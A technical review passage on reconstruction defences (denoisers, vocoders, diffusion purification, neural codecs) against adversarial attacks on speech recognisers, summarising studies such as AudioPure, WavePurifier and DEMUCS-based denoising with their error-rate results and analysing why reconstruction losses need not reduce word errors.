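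Here $z$ is the random noise, and $L_{\text{spec}}$ is the average over the three window lengths. The formula omits the mel-spectrogram for brevity. If the discriminator cannot tell real speech from generated speech and outputs 0.5 for everything, its loss is 0.5.

The discriminator term helps when several clean waveforms would fit the same input. The lowest expected L1 loss then comes from the median of the candidates at each sample, which may not resemble speech, and a discriminator can learn to reject such outputs. But the discriminator does not receive the mel-spectrogram, so it could give a perfect score to fluent speech with the wrong words. Only the spectral loss compares the output with the original recording.

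### A denoiser against the Kenansville attack

Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021) combined three of these losses in *Perceptual-Based Deep-Learning Denoiser as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems*. They started from a publicly available DEMUCS denoiser that Défossez and colleagues had trained on ordinary background noise with L1 and spectral losses. When Défossez and colleagues mixed LibriSpeech recordings with similar noise as loud as the speech, the denoiser reduced the speech recogniser's WER from 12.0% to 6.9%. On clean recordings, it raised WER only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.2%.

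Sreeram and colleagues fine-tuned the denoiser for ten epochs on recordings of 28 speakers with added white and pink noise, at signal-to-noise ratios between 18 and 30 dB. They minimised

$$L = 0.45\,L_1 + 0.45\,L_{\text{spec}} + 0.45\,L_{\text{perc}}$$

and kept the perceptual network fixed. Equal weights do not mean equal influence. A common factor of 0.45 merely rescales the total, and the balance between the terms depends on how large each of them happens to be.

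The test used an attack from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019). The attack is named after Kenansville, a town in Florida, because a recogniser transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville". It is designed for people who want to evade automated telephone surveillance and have no access to the recogniser. The attack splits a recording into frequency components, discards those below a threshold and reassembles the rest. The attacker adjusts the threshold until the system transcribes the result incorrectly, which takes fewer than 15 attempts. The attack is untargeted and uses no gradients.

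In this case the perturbation $\delta$ consists of the discarded components with their sign reversed. A signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB means that the attacker has removed 1% of the recording's energy, and 10 dB means 10%. The recogniser was DeepSpeech 2 and the test recordings came from LibriSpeech. The table shows WER in per cent against the true transcript:

| Defence | 10 dB | 15 dB | 20 dB | 25 dB | 30 dB | No attack |
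|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.38 | 56.53 | 27.69 | 14.81 | 11.35 | 9.92 |
| MP3 compression | 85.19 | 62.59 | 36.22 | 22.74 | 17.08 | 13.08 |
| DEMUCS as released | 70.42 | 43.46 | 21.73 | 13.81 | 11.17 | 9.99 |
| DEMUCS fine-tuned with perceptual loss | 71.31 | 42.04 | 19.93 | 12.59 | 10.82 | 10.03 |

At 20 dB, the fine-tuned denoiser prevented somewhat less than half of the errors that the attack had added, and it barely raised the error rate on clean speech. For comparison, Sreeram and colleagues cite Abdullah and colleagues' test of adversarial training at the same attack strength. Adversarial training gave a relative WER reduction of about 36%, compared with 28% for the denoiser, but nearly doubled the error rate on clean recordings.

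Most of the denoiser's benefit came from the released DEMUCS model, which was trained without the perceptual loss and accounts for 6.0 of the 7.8 points gained at 20 dB. The other 1.8 points came from fine-tuning, but the perceptual loss may not be the cause, because fine-tuning changed the training data as well as the loss. Sreeram and colleagues did not report a model fine-tuned on the same noisy recordings without the perceptual loss. The noise added for fine-tuning ranged from 18 to 30 dB, and fine-tuning helped at 15 dB and above but slightly hurt at 10 dB. This would also make sense if the noise levels mattered more than the loss. Sreeram and colleagues consider the 10 dB result unimportant in practice, because a listener would almost certainly notice such a strong attack.

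The training data also differed from the attack. The denoiser learned to remove white and pink noise, which add energy to the weak parts of a spectrum, whereas the Kenansville attack removes those weak parts. A log-magnitude loss would strongly penalise a missing component, but only if the training pairs included recordings with missing components. The denoiser may have helped because it had learned what speech generally looks like and used that to fill some of the gaps.

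### A vocoder in front of two recognisers

Żelasko and colleagues trained a Parallel WaveGAN vocoder on 100,000 LibriSpeech utterances and used it to resynthesise every recording before recognition. They tested it with DeepSpeech 2, which uses CTC, and with a Transformer from the Espresso toolkit that generates text token by token. The table gives their results for the targeted "imperceptible" attack on 100 utterances. "Noise-trained" means they added Gaussian noise to the recogniser's training data.

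| Recogniser and defence | Benign WER | Ground-truth WER | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, no defence | 10.9 | 102.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSpeech 2, vocoder | 14.1 | 48.0 | 101.8 |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise-trained, vocoder | 17.0 | 37.2 | 102.4 |
| The same, also trained on resynthesised audio | 11.3 | 42.3 | 102.0 |
| Espresso, no defence | 4.4 | 102.6 | 4.0 |
| Espresso, vocoder | 5.3 | 37.4 | 100.1 |
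| Espresso, noise-trained, vocoder | 5.2 | 15.8 | 101.7 |

The vocoder stopped the attacker from getting the chosen phrase, but both recognisers still got more than a third of the words wrong. Noise training helped Espresso considerably when combined with the vocoder, but was almost useless against this attack on its own, with a ground-truth WER of 99.7% and a target WER of 12.6%.

DeepSpeech performed less well with the vocoder. Noise training and the vocoder together raised its benign WER from 10.9% without a defence to 17.0%. Żelasko and colleagues suspected that DeepSpeech was not robust to the vocoder's artefacts, so they retrained it on LibriSpeech recordings passed through the vocoder, again with added noise. Benign WER fell to 11.3%. Under a seven-step PGD attack with a maximum norm of 0.001, WER fell from 31.4% to 12.9%.

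Retraining raised the ground-truth WER under stronger attacks, from 37.2% to 42.3% under the imperceptible attack and from 34.0% to 65.2% under FGSM with a maximum norm of 0.01. Apparently the retrained recogniser had learned to transcribe vocoder speech, which removes errors caused by the artefacts but not those caused by the part of the perturbation that gets through the vocoder. Retraining also gives up the main practical advantage of a reconstruction defence, that it works with an unmodified recogniser.

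In all of these tests the attacker knew the recogniser but not the vocoder. Żelasko and colleagues then let the attacker compute gradients through the vocoder and the noise-trained DeepSpeech together:

| Attacker's knowledge | Ground-truth WER, imperceptible attack | Target WER, imperceptible attack | Ground-truth WER, PGD at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser only | 37.2 | 102.4 | 32.1 |
| Recogniser and vocoder | 97.6 | 93.0 | 76.7 |

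Almost all of the protection for the speaker's words disappeared. The vocoder is differentiable, so the attacker can search for a perturbation that changes the mel-spectrogram in a way the vocoder reproduces. The spectral loss trains the vocoder to reproduce whatever spectrogram it receives, so no part of its training prepared it to resist this.

The attacker still failed to produce the target phrase, as Żelasko and colleagues emphasise, but this is weaker evidence of protection than it seems because the attack on DeepSpeech ran for at most 100 steps in its first stage and 25 in its second, with settings chosen to work against the undefended recogniser. Joshi and colleagues later found, with another recogniser, that the number of steps matters a lot when an attack aims for a target phrase. The white-box test also covered only DeepSpeech, because attacking Espresso together with the vocoder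 would have taken too much computation.

Both studies are early and tested recognisers that have since been replaced. Żelasko and colleagues wrote in 2021 that DeepSpeech had fallen behind the state of the art, and included Espresso for that reason. The percentages are weak evidence of how well the same front ends would protect a recogniser like Whisper. The feature-and-vocoder attack that Liao and colleagues used against Whisper in 2026 is probably also harder for a vocoder to undo, because the attacked audio is itself vocoder output and contains no arbitrary waveform noise.

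### Clean speech, random noise or stored attacks

The training pairs determine what a defence learns to remove, because the reconstruction loss is calculated only on them. Żelasko and colleagues' vocoder needed only clean speech for training, because its input, a mel-spectrogram, can be calculated from the target recording. This training requires no assumption about the attack, but it also includes no examples of damage to repair, so the defence relies on the spectrogram discarding the perturbation.

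Sreeram and colleagues used pairs of noisy and clean speech, which are easy to obtain in any quantity. However, recognisers already tolerate random noise quite well. Prescott and colleagues found this for both Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser trained with CTC. At a maximum norm of 0.02, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 5.2% with random noise and 34.1% under attack. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap for a recogniser based on the speech encoder HuBERT, which had a WER of 10% with Gaussian noise and 193% under an attack of equal energy. A denoiser trained on random noise therefore spends much of its training learning to remove noise that hardly affects the transcript.

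Training a denoiser on stored attacks is closer to the real task. A developer attacks many recordings in advance, saves the results and trains the denoiser to map them back to the originals. *Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement* (2020), an early example, reports that adding adversarial examples to the training data of a speech enhancement network improved both speech quality and WER under attack. Sreeram and colleagues suggested training on perturbations from specific attacks as the next step for their denoiser. Joshi and colleagues trained a denoiser on stored attacks with the multi-resolution spectral loss, but it failed against adaptive attacks.

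Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the options directly in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*. Their perturbations targeted speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, so the results may not carry over fully to transcription. They measured how closely the processed waveform matched the original, and also ran speech recognition on it. Some perturbations came from iterative attacks that follow a model's gradients, similar to PGD, and others came from a feedforward network trained to generate a perturbation in one pass.

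| How they trained the remover | Iterative attacks | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of noisy and clean speech | Not removed | Not removed |
| Pairs of attacked and clean speech | Hardly reduced | Largely removed |
| Jointly with the network that generates the perturbation | Not applicable | Almost eliminated |

Training on noise weakened the effect on speaker recognition, but it did not restore the original recording and made the speech less useful for other purposes. Training on stored attacks worked only against the feedforward network's attacks, likely because that network applies one fixed function to every recording, and a second network can learn to predict its output. An iterative attack recomputes gradients for each recording, so its perturbation is harder to predict from the audio alone.

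The joint training in the last row used a different kind of loss. The remover estimates a correction $\delta'$, which it adds to the attacked recording, and its loss compares the components of $\delta'$ with those of the true perturbation. The aim is the same as with an ordinary waveform loss, because

$$\hat{x} - x = (x + \delta + \delta') - x = \delta + \delta'$$

so a correction that exactly cancels the perturbation also restores the clean waveform. The near-perfect result requires an attacker who trains together with the defender. This makes sense in voice privacy, where the same party may want to disguise a speaker and later restore the recording, but not for a recogniser under attack.

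### Reconstruction defences since 2025

Several recent reconstruction defences protect speaker verification rather than transcription. Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to a claimed person. *MDD* (2025) cleans the mel-spectrogram with one network and turns it back into audio with HiFi-GAN, a pretrained vocoder that stays fixed, so the vocoder's reconstruction losses are not used to train the defence. The cleaning network also receives a transcript of the recording, which a defence for speech recognition would not have.

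Purification that improves robustness can also degrade the speech. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) measured speech quality and Whisper's WER on clean and attacked recordings after applying several purification methods. The variant based on Gaussian noise made speaker verification more robust but damaged fidelity and intelligibility the most. Speaker verification can tolerate garbled words if the voice is still recognisable, but transcription cannot, so a good result in speaker verification is not enough to recommend a purifier for speech recognition.

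Zhang and colleagues train on both noise and precomputed attacks to protect speech tokenisers, which turn audio into the discrete symbols many language models use as input. Their own attack pushes the internal representations of several speech encoders away from those of the clean recording, and they report that it remains effective after denoising. To defend against such attacks, they built ROSETok, a tokeniser that can also rebuild the audio. They first trained it on about 97,000 hours of English and Chinese speech, with Gaussian noise added to the input and the clean recording as the target. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 attacked LibriSpeech utterances, whose perturbations they had computed against a fixed set of other encoders, not against ROSETok itself.

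ROSETok is trained with a reconstruction loss, a discriminator and a third term that none of the earlier defences had. This term compares the encoder's representation of the damaged input with the representation that Whisper's encoder produces from the clean recording. Its weight is 5, compared with 15 for the reconstruction loss. The term rewards the tokeniser for preserving information that a recogniser uses, even when losing it would barely change the waveform. It needs no transcripts, but it does need a pretrained recogniser.

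A denoiser can itself be attacked. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, hid adversarial noise under the original speech so that the enhanced output conveyed an entirely different meaning. The attack worked on current predictive models, which, like DEMUCS, estimate the clean signal directly from noisy speech. If such a model processes the audio first, even a perfect recogniser would transcribe the attacker's sentence. Makarov and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the models' expressiveness, since a network that can rebuild badly damaged speech can also produce speech that was not in the input. Diffusion models that use random sampling to generate their output were inherently more robust to the attack.

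## Diffusion models and neural codecs used as defences

Diffusion models and neural audio codecs can rebuild speech without training on attacked recordings. Developers usually train both on ordinary audio, without transcripts or a recogniser, and often release the trained models. A defender then only has to choose how strongly the model processes a recording, by setting the number of noising steps in a diffusion model or the number of codebooks in a codec.

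### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

Training uses a fixed schedule of $N$ steps. Each step shrinks the recording slightly and adds Gaussian noise with variance $\beta_n$. The noise from several steps adds up to Gaussian noise again, so a program can jump from the clean recording $x_0$ straight to step $n$:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \bar\alpha_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-\beta_i)$$

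DiffWave, the diffusion model in AudioPure, has 200 steps, over which $\beta_n$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. After three steps, the speech still has 99.97% of its amplitude and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.024. After 200 steps, the noise drowns out almost all of the speech.

For each training example, the program picks a recording, a random step and a random noise signal, and mixes them with the formula above. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and the step number and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared error of this estimate:

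$$L_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\, n,\, \epsilon}\; \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_n, n) \big\|_2^2$$

An estimate of the noise also provides an estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the clean recording, because the mixing formula can be solved for $x_0$. The two errors are proportional:

$$\|\hat{x}_0 - x_0\|_2^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_n}{\bar\alpha_n}\, \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_n, n) \big\|_2^2$$

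The noise-prediction loss is therefore a reconstruction loss, the mean squared error of the waveform weighted differently at each noise level. In this respect the training resembles Sreeram and colleagues' fine-tuning on noisy speech, but with 200 noise levels, from almost inaudible to overwhelming.

### Adding noise to remove a perturbation

A network trained on random noise may leave a computed perturbation in place. Purification deals with this by adding random noise to the attacked recording first, which makes the input look more like the training data. The defender chooses a step $n^*$ and calculates

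$$x_{n^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{n^*}}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{n^*}}\; z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The model then runs backwards from $n^*$ to 0. At each step it subtracts part of the estimated noise, rescales the result and adds a small amount of fresh noise $z'$ of size $\sigma_n$:

$$x_{n-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_n}} \left( x_n - \frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\; \epsilon_\theta(x_n, n) \right) + \sigma_n z'$$

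The recogniser receives the final output. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AudioPure, which applies this procedure to waveforms. AudioPure is adapted from a defence for images, but it changes the size of the fresh noise because the usual setting for images left the audio noisy.

If a clean recording and its attacked version receive the same noise, the difference between them becomes $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{n^*}}\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the original perturbation. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *WavePurifier* that noising therefore removes the perturbation, since $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{n^*}}$ approaches zero as the number of steps grows. But three DiffWave steps shrink the perturbation by only 0.03%, so purification with so few steps has to work by covering the perturbation with noise.

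Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The table shows the percentage of spoken digits that a classifier recognised correctly under a ten-step PGD attack. The first row is calculated from DiffWave's schedule.

| | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the added noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.074 |
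| Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.002$ | 3 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.004$ | 0 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.008$ | 0 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.016$ | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

With too few diffusion steps, the perturbation remains in the audio. Accuracy reaches about 70% once the standard deviation of the noise is slightly more than twice $\varepsilon$. If there are too many steps, the noise also covers the speech, and the model has to generate replacements for the parts it can't recover. At ten steps, accuracy is between 63% and 68% for every attack strength, so most of the remaining errors probably come from lost speech.

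The best number of steps also depends on how loud the recording is. Two steps add noise 15 dB below speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, but only 5 dB below speech with an amplitude of 0.03. Unless the defender adjusts the volume first, a quiet recording loses more detail than a loud one.

Noise much larger than the perturbation does not hide it completely. At $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and three steps, the noise is about 12 times as large as the perturbation in each sample. But a one-second recording has 16,000 samples, and someone who knew the clean recording and the perturbation could combine the evidence from all of them to detect the perturbation at about ten standard deviations. An attacker who optimises through the defence may find patterns that survive the noise in this way.

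### AudioPure on single words

Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure against an attacker who knew the whole defence and calculated gradients through the reverse process. The task was to classify ten spoken digits, so they report accuracy rather than WER. With three diffusion steps, AudioPure was 97% accurate on clean recordings and 84% accurate under a 100-step PGD attack with a maximum-norm limit of $\varepsilon = 0.002$. Adversarial training achieved 100% and 71%, and a low-pass filter 100% and 1%. When the attacker limited the Euclidean norm instead, AudioPure stayed at 84%, while adversarial training, which had used maximum-norm attacks, fell to 65%.

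Training on attacks did not help the diffusion model. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned DiffWave on recordings perturbed to change their spectrograms as much as possible, with a loss that compared the purified waveform and spectrogram with the clean ones. Accuracy against a 70-step PGD attack was 82% with fine-tuning and 84% without it. They also trained an ordinary denoiser on stored attacks, as Joshi and colleagues had done, and its accuracy against the 70-step attack was 1%.

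Replacing the waveform diffusion model with one for spectrograms raised clean accuracy to 99% but lowered accuracy under the Euclidean attack to 49%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the spectrogram discards too much information.

Wu and colleagues also combined purification with randomised smoothing by denoising each noisy copy before the vote. With strong noise, they could guarantee the correct answer for 40% of the digits against any perturbation with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.25, about the size of the Euclidean attack. A classifier trained on noisy audio achieved 39%. The guarantee covers far fewer recordings than the 84% that were still classified correctly under the actual attack, so a better attack might find more failures. *DiffHammer* (2024) describes a stronger attack on diffusion-based purification that is effective within 10 to 30 iterations, and questions how reliable these defences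 are. It also considers attackers who submit the same input repeatedly, which can succeed because the purifier's output is random.

Even on single words, the results depend on the data. On recordings of four keywords, AudioPure was 91% accurate on clean audio but only 61% accurate under a ten-step attack, although Wu and colleagues had first fine-tuned DiffWave on the keywords. A digit or keyword classifier chooses from a short list, so it can tolerate distortion that would make a transcription system get several words wrong.

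### WavePurifier on longer utterances

Guo and colleagues extended purification to recordings of about five seconds from TIMIT, a corpus of read sentences. They fine-tuned an image diffusion model on clean speech spectrograms, cut into squares of 256 by 256 values. Their defence, WavePurifier, adds noise to each square and removes it again, using several step counts, then combines different frequency bands from the results. It uses 56 steps below 2 kHz and 40 above. These counts are not comparable with AudioPure's, because AudioPure uses DiffWave, a different model with a different noise schedule. A conventional noise-reduction program then removes leftover noise.

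The diffusion model generates the magnitudes in the final spectrogram, but the phase comes from the attacked recording, so any part of the perturbation in the phase bypasses the purifier. Żelasko and colleagues' vocoder avoided this problem by generating its own phase.

The test used 100 pairs of recordings and target phrases, and three targeted attacks on the recognisers DeepSpeech and Lingvo. The first, which Carlini and Wagner published in 2018, lowers the CTC loss for the target phrase while keeping the perturbation small. The second uses a model of human hearing to hide the perturbation, and the third, SpecPatch, adds a patch to the spectrogram. Guo and colleagues report that, after purification, the average character error rate (CER) against the true transcript was about 10% for the first attack, 5% for the second and 20% for SpecPatch. The WER for SpecPatch was about 30%. These results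 were all better than those of both AudioPure variants, which Guo and colleagues ran on the recordings in short pieces.

Guo and colleagues count a purification as successful if CER is below 25%, and by this measure WavePurifier succeeded on 98% to 100% of recordings. The threshold is generous, since every SpecPatch recording counted as a success even though about three words in ten were wrong.

All three attacks targeted only the recogniser. Guo and colleagues could not run an adaptive attack because the gradients did not fit into their graphics card's 11 GB of memory. They argue that an attacker with limited computing power would face the same obstacle, and cite results from earlier diffusion defences. Their argument depends on the computing power available to attackers in 2024 and doesn't show how WavePurifier would perform against an attacker with better hardware.

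### Whole sentences from Common Voice

In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues applied AudioPure's waveform method to 900 sentences from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings. They placed the pretrained DiffWave model, unchanged, in front of DeepSpeech and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for up to 5,000 iterations. The attacker knew the recogniser but not the purifier.

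Two forward steps were enough to reduce the attack's success rate to zero for short, medium and long sentences. Kühne and colleagues therefore describe the defence as complete, but they count an attack as successful only if the transcript matches the target phrase exactly. The user's own words did not come back. The table shows the results for the 300 long sentences in per cent, with their recognition scores converted to CER:

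| Forward steps | Exact target phrase | CER, clean | CER, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.3 | 13.9 | 75.3 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 26.0 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 35.2 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 42.1 | 56.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 47.8 | 55.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 52.5 | 55.6 |

After two steps, 60% of characters were wrong under attack, and CER on clean recordings had more than doubled. Kühne and colleagues do not report WER, which would very likely be higher than CER because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong.

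The damage to clean speech probably has more than one cause. DiffWave's developers trained its unconditional version on spoken digits, so full sentences were most likely outside its training distribution. DeepSpeech may also transcribe poorly when purification leaves noise and artefacts, as it did with Żelasko and colleagues' vocoder. Whisper seems much less affected, since AudioPure raised its WER on clean speech only slightly in Liao and colleagues' test.

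Kühne and colleagues found purification more useful for detecting attacks. They transcribe a recording before and after two-step purification and flag it if the CER between the two transcripts exceeds 57%. This caught between 94% and 98% of the attacks, but also flagged about a fifth of the clean recordings. The method can work even when the transcript after purification is poor, as long as purification changes the transcript much more for attacked recordings than for clean ones.

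### Choosing the number of steps by recognition results

The noise-prediction loss gives no indication of how many steps a defence should use. Guo and colleagues first looked for a theoretical answer. They added the distance between the noised attacked and clean spectrograms, which falls with more steps, to an upper bound on the reconstruction error, which rises. The minimum depends on unknown constants, so the formula gives no usable number. They also concede that the distance itself "is meaningless in a speech recognition task" and replace it with a score based on transcripts:

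$$\text{CER}\big(f(\hat{x}_n),\, y\big) - 0.1 \cdot \text{CER}\big(f(x_n),\, y^{\text{target}}\big)$$

Here $x_n$ is the attacked recording after $n$ noising steps and $\hat{x}_n$ is the purified version. A low score means that the recogniser recovers the true words and the noise has destroyed the attacker's phrase. Guo and colleagues tried up to 100 steps and found the lowest score at 40 for all three attacks. They then tried about 400 combinations for the two lower frequency bands on every attacked recording.

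Error rates have no usable gradient, but the developer can still pick the best of a few whole numbers by trying each one. This would not work for the diffusion model's millions of weights, so recognition results influence only the strength of the defence and not what the model has learned.

The best number of diffusion steps also depends on the metric. On the long sentences that Kühne and colleagues tested, two steps are enough to block the target phrase, four give the lowest CER under attack, and zero give the lowest CER on clean speech. Guo and colleagues don't describe using separate recordings to choose the number of steps, so WavePurifier's error rates may partly reflect tuning to these particular attacks.

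### How neural codecs compress speech

A neural codec shortens audio to a sequence of code numbers and rebuilds the waveform from them. An encoder network $E$ turns the recording into a sequence of vectors. Residual vector quantisation then replaces each vector with a sum of entries from fixed tables, called codebooks. The first codebook supplies the entry nearest to the vector, the second supplies the entry nearest to what is left over, and so on:

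$$r_1 = E(x), \qquad q_k = \arg\min_{e \,\in\, \mathcal{C}_k} \|r_k - e\|_2, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

$$\hat{x} = G\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\Big)$$

$\mathcal{C}_k$ is the $k$-th codebook, $K$ is the number of codebooks in use, and $G$ is the decoder network that generates the waveform. Prescott and colleagues tested EnCodec and DAC with six codebooks, at 4,500 bits per second, and Mimi with 32, at 4,400 bits per second. Mimi's bitrate is similar despite the extra codebooks because it produces fewer vectors per second.

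Codec developers usually combine several losses:

$$L = \lambda_R\, R(\hat{x}, x) + \lambda_D\, L_{\text{disc}} + \lambda_C \sum_{k} \big\| r_k - \text{sg}(q_k) \big\|_2^2$$

The reconstruction loss $R$ compares spectrograms at several resolutions, and in EnCodec it also compares waveforms. The adversarial loss $L_{\text{disc}}$ comes from discriminators, as in Parallel WaveGAN. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the networks, not to attacks on recognisers. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the chosen codebook entries. The symbol sg means that training treats $q_k$ as a constant, so this term changes the encoder but not the codebook. EnCodec moves the codebook entries towards the encoder's outputs with a running average, and DAC does so with a separate loss term.

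Choosing the nearest codebook entry has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, as does counting word errors. Codec training therefore uses a surrogate gradient. The forward pass runs the real quantiser, and the backward pass copies the gradient from the quantiser's output to its input as if the two were equal.

Mimi's training departs from this recipe by dropping the reconstruction loss and relying on discriminators, including a comparison of their internal activations for real and decoded audio. Another loss trains the first codebook to match features from WavLM, a pretrained speech encoder, so that its codes carry more of the linguistic content. ROSETok has a similar term, which compares its representation with Whisper's, but Mimi's developers wanted codes that suit a spoken language model, not protection against attacks.

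### Why coarse quantisation might discard a perturbation

Suppose the encoder's output is a single number, and three codebooks contain the entries {−1, 0, 1}, {−0.3, 0, 0.3} and {−0.1, 0, 0.1}. A clean recording gives 0.83, and an attack changes it to 0.86. The codebooks then produce these values:

| Codebooks in use | Clean (0.83) | Attacked (0.86) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
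| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With one codebook, the perturbation disappears because the clean and perturbed values have the same nearest entry. However, the output is further from the clean value than with three codebooks (an error of 0.17 instead of 0.03), and such errors can cause the recogniser to get words wrong. With two codebooks, the attack moves the residual across the midpoint between two entries, which increases a difference of 0.03 to 0.3. Coarse quantisation can therefore erase or amplify a perturbation, depending on how close the clean value is to a boundary between entries, and an attacker who knows the codec can design perturbations to cross these boundaries.

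The commitment loss should help somewhat, since it keeps the encoder's output for ordinary audio close to codebook entries and away from the boundaries between them. But the standard losses do not limit how far a small change in the waveform can move the encoder's output, so a tiny perturbation may be large by the time it reaches the quantiser.

Codecs are usually trained to work with different numbers of codebooks, so the defender can choose the number $K$ after training, as with the number of diffusion steps. Prescott and colleagues found that intermediate values of $K$ gave the lowest WER when the attacker ignored the codec, but this advantage largely disappeared under an attack adapted to the quantiser.

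### Purifiers trained for a later task

A purifier that suits one task can fail at another, such as deepfake detection. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, point out that a detector relies on subtle traces of speech synthesis. A purifier that restores intelligible words can remove these traces and make a fake recording look genuine. Kayhan and Yan therefore fine-tuned their diffusion model on both real and synthetic speech, which changes what the model learns to restore.

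They also vary the strength of purification. The system first purifies each recording lightly. If this changes the detector's score by more than a threshold, the system purifies the recording more strongly. Otherwise the detector receives the original. A speech recogniser could use the same method to avoid adding errors to clean speech. If Kühne and colleagues' detector were used to select which recordings to purify, about four fifths of clean recordings would skip purification.

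Voice cloning requires even finer detail. Some people add perturbations to their own recordings to prevent others from copying their voice, and *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how well purification defeats this protection. AudioPure and WavePurifier removed much of the perturbation, but they also made different speakers more alike. Fan and colleagues added a second model that learns to turn purified clean speech back into the original. Its training needs no perturbed recordings, because clean and perturbed recordings look similar after purification. A speech recognition defence could also learn to repair artefacts from pairs of purified and original clean speech, but it could not use the phoneme sequence that guides Fan and colleagues' model, because they derive it from a transcript.

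Work on speaker verification has changed the training loss the most. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* compares AudioPure with a version that adds the noise but never removes it, and finds almost the same robustness, so the denoising network, the only trained part, contributed little to the protection. The paper instead proposes a network that predicts helpful noise for each recording. Training passes clean and attacked recordings through this network and a frozen verification system, and rewards outputs that the system scores as similar to the real speaker.

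Leaving the noise in place would be riskier when transcribing with a recogniser like DeepSpeech than with Whisper. In Prescott and colleagues' test, random noise about as strong as one or two DiffWave steps hardly raised Whisper's WER. Training a purifier in the same way for speech recognition would mean replacing speaker similarity with a recogniser loss.

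## Why a lower training loss need not mean fewer word errors

A developer who trains a defence on a reconstruction loss and judges it by WER assumes that an output closer to the clean recording has a lower recogniser loss, and that a lower recogniser loss means fewer wrong words. Both assumptions are often true, but if either fails, a lower training loss may not reduce WER.

### From reconstruction loss to recogniser loss

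The defence's output is the clean recording plus a residual, $g(x') = x + r$. The residual contains any part of the perturbation that the defence left in, any speech that it removed and any artefacts that it added. If the residual is small, the change in the recogniser loss is roughly the error in each sample times the sensitivity of the loss to that sample, added up over all $T$ samples:

$$L(f(x+r),\, y) - L(f(x),\, y) \;\approx\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\, r_t, \qquad c_t = \frac{\partial L(f(x),\, y)}{\partial x_t}$$

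The L1 loss and the squared error measure only the size of the residual, but the harm also depends on whether each $r_t$ has the same sign as the gradient $c_t$.

Take one second of audio, which is 16,000 samples. Every sample is off by 0.001, and the gradient has a magnitude of 0.5 everywhere, with signs that vary from sample to sample. Three residuals of this size have the same reconstruction loss but very different effects:

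| Signs of the residual | L1 loss | Mean squared error | Change in recogniser loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the gradient's | 0.001 | 0.000001 | +8 |
| Random | 0.001 | 0.000001 | typically 0.06 up or down |
| Opposite to the gradient's | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −8 |

If the signs match, the 16,000 contributions of 0.0005 add up to 8. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 126 (the square root of 16,000) times the size of a single contribution. The aligned residual therefore does about 126 times as much harm as a typical random one.

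A defence can greatly reduce the reconstruction loss and still leave most of this difference. If it shrinks the aligned residual to a tenth of its size without changing the signs, the L1 loss falls by 90% and the squared error by 99%. The remaining residual still raises the recogniser loss by 0.8, nearly 13 times the typical effect of the full-size random residual.

FGSM and PGD choose perturbations whose signs align with the gradient of the recogniser's loss. A denoiser trained on random noise encounters almost no aligned errors, and its training loss does not reward removing them first.

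Lowering the L1 reconstruction loss lowers the worst-case damage because, to first order, the change in the recogniser loss cannot exceed $T$ times the L1 loss times the largest gradient magnitude. But defences with the same L1 loss can cause anything from no harm to the worst case.

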